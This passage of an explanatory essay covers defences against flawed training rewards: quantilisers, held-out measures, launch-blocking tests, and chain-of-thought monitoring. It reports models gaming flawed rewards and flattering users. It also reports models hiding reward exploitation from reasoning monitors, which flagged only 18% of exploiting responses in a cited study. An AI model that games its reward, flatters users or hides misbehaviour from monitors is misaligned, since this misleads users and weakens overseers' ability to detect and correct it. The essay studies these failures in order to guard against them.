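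Let D(a) be the probability of response a under ordinary behaviour. The top group has a total probability of q, so choosing within that group means dividing each response's probability by q. Everything else gets zero. The quantiliser's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from response a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)h(a).

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, however wrong the reward is. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster with probability 0.00001, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 0.001. This quantiliser's KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A developer who only limited the KL divergence to 4.6 nats could get a policy that causes the disaster 46% of the time.

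Best-of-100 sampling also makes no response more than 100 times as likely, so it has the same limit on harm. But the response it picks ranks on average at the 99.0th percentile of reward, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm does better than the quantiliser.

The proof requires that hidden benefits never offset hidden harms when harm is averaged over ordinary responses. Suppose half of all ordinary responses do 10 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 10 points of unmeasured harm. The average harm is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee fails if the reward can underestimate true performance by an unlimited amount.

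Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human play in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move. Agents that maximised the flawed reward did badly in all three games, and the quantilisers did better in each. But quantilisers did clearly better than imitation of the human players only in the robot game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

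### Where quantilisers fall short

A quantiliser needs a safe starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy one would come from. If a language model already agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, the upper bound on that probability at q = 0.01 is 20, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering q also seems to improve performance until the quantiliser fails, perhaps suddenly.

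The limit applies to success as well as to harm. If the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further, since even small risks add up. The problem is worse when harm requires a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with a probability of 0.01 under ordinary behaviour. Ordinary behaviour completes all three once in a million times, but a quantiliser that chooses each step separately at q = 0.01 could take all three with certainty. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions, under an independence assumption about costs.

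### Keeping a measure out of training

The second defence leaves optimisation as strong as before but reserves one measure for testing. Training tends to favour responses that its own measure overrates, but not those that the reserved measure overrates, unless the two measures make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example of selection for noise, responses that scored 5 points above average were on average only 4 points better. Suppose a held-out measure has errors of the same size. If these errors are independent of those in the trained score, the held-out measure gives those responses the correct average of 4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it gives an average of 4.6, and most of the 1-point exaggeration goes unnoticed.

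The measure becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. If 20 candidates all flatter users on 10% of prompts and each is tested on 400 prompts, the best will typically appear to do so on only about 7%, by luck. Testing on new prompts would expose that luck, but not a blind spot in the measure, such as a failure to notice implied agreement. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they are in effect searching for a version that exploits the blind spot.

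Selecting among candidates is a much weaker form of search than training. Picking one of 20 candidates makes any flaw at most 20 times as likely, but these factors multiply across rounds if each round starts from the last winner. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and often tested many small adjustments separately for each update, so a fixed test can influence many decisions.

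### Tests that can stop a launch

A held-out measure protects users only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the tests that could block a launch were mostly those for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress.

Afterwards, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. This works like a hard constraint on whole models, since popularity with users can't make up for a failed test. However, people still decide what counts as failure, and commercial pressure may affect their judgement.

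A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is another measure worth protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but it also reports researchers' worry that changes in training could undermine it. Penalising what a monitor flags can reduce misbehaviour, but it can also hide it.

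Keeping a model's reasoning away from graders takes care. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI accidentally let automated graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Even reasoning that no grader sees can fail to reveal that a model is exploiting its reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, and scored only the final answers. In one task, the models learned to write far more than the word limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across all tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. These rewards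 were unusually perverse, so ordinary training may do less damage.

### The case for training on a known fault

The drawback of keeping a measure out of training is that it can detect a fault without correcting it. If every candidate flatters users on 18–22% of prompts, choosing the best one still leaves a rate of about 18%. A reward for correction could bring it much lower.

OpenAI's experience supports this objection. It trained GPT-5 with sycophancy scores as a reward, and the model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Keeping those scores out of training would have given OpenAI a cleaner measurement but a model that flattered users more.

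Developers can train on one measure and test with another if the two have different errors. For example, they might train on an AI judge's sycophancy scores and test with factual questions and human reviewers who don't know the user's opinion. Splitting one set of prompts between training and testing is easier and shows whether the model has merely memorised the training prompts, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that the same judge makes on both halves.
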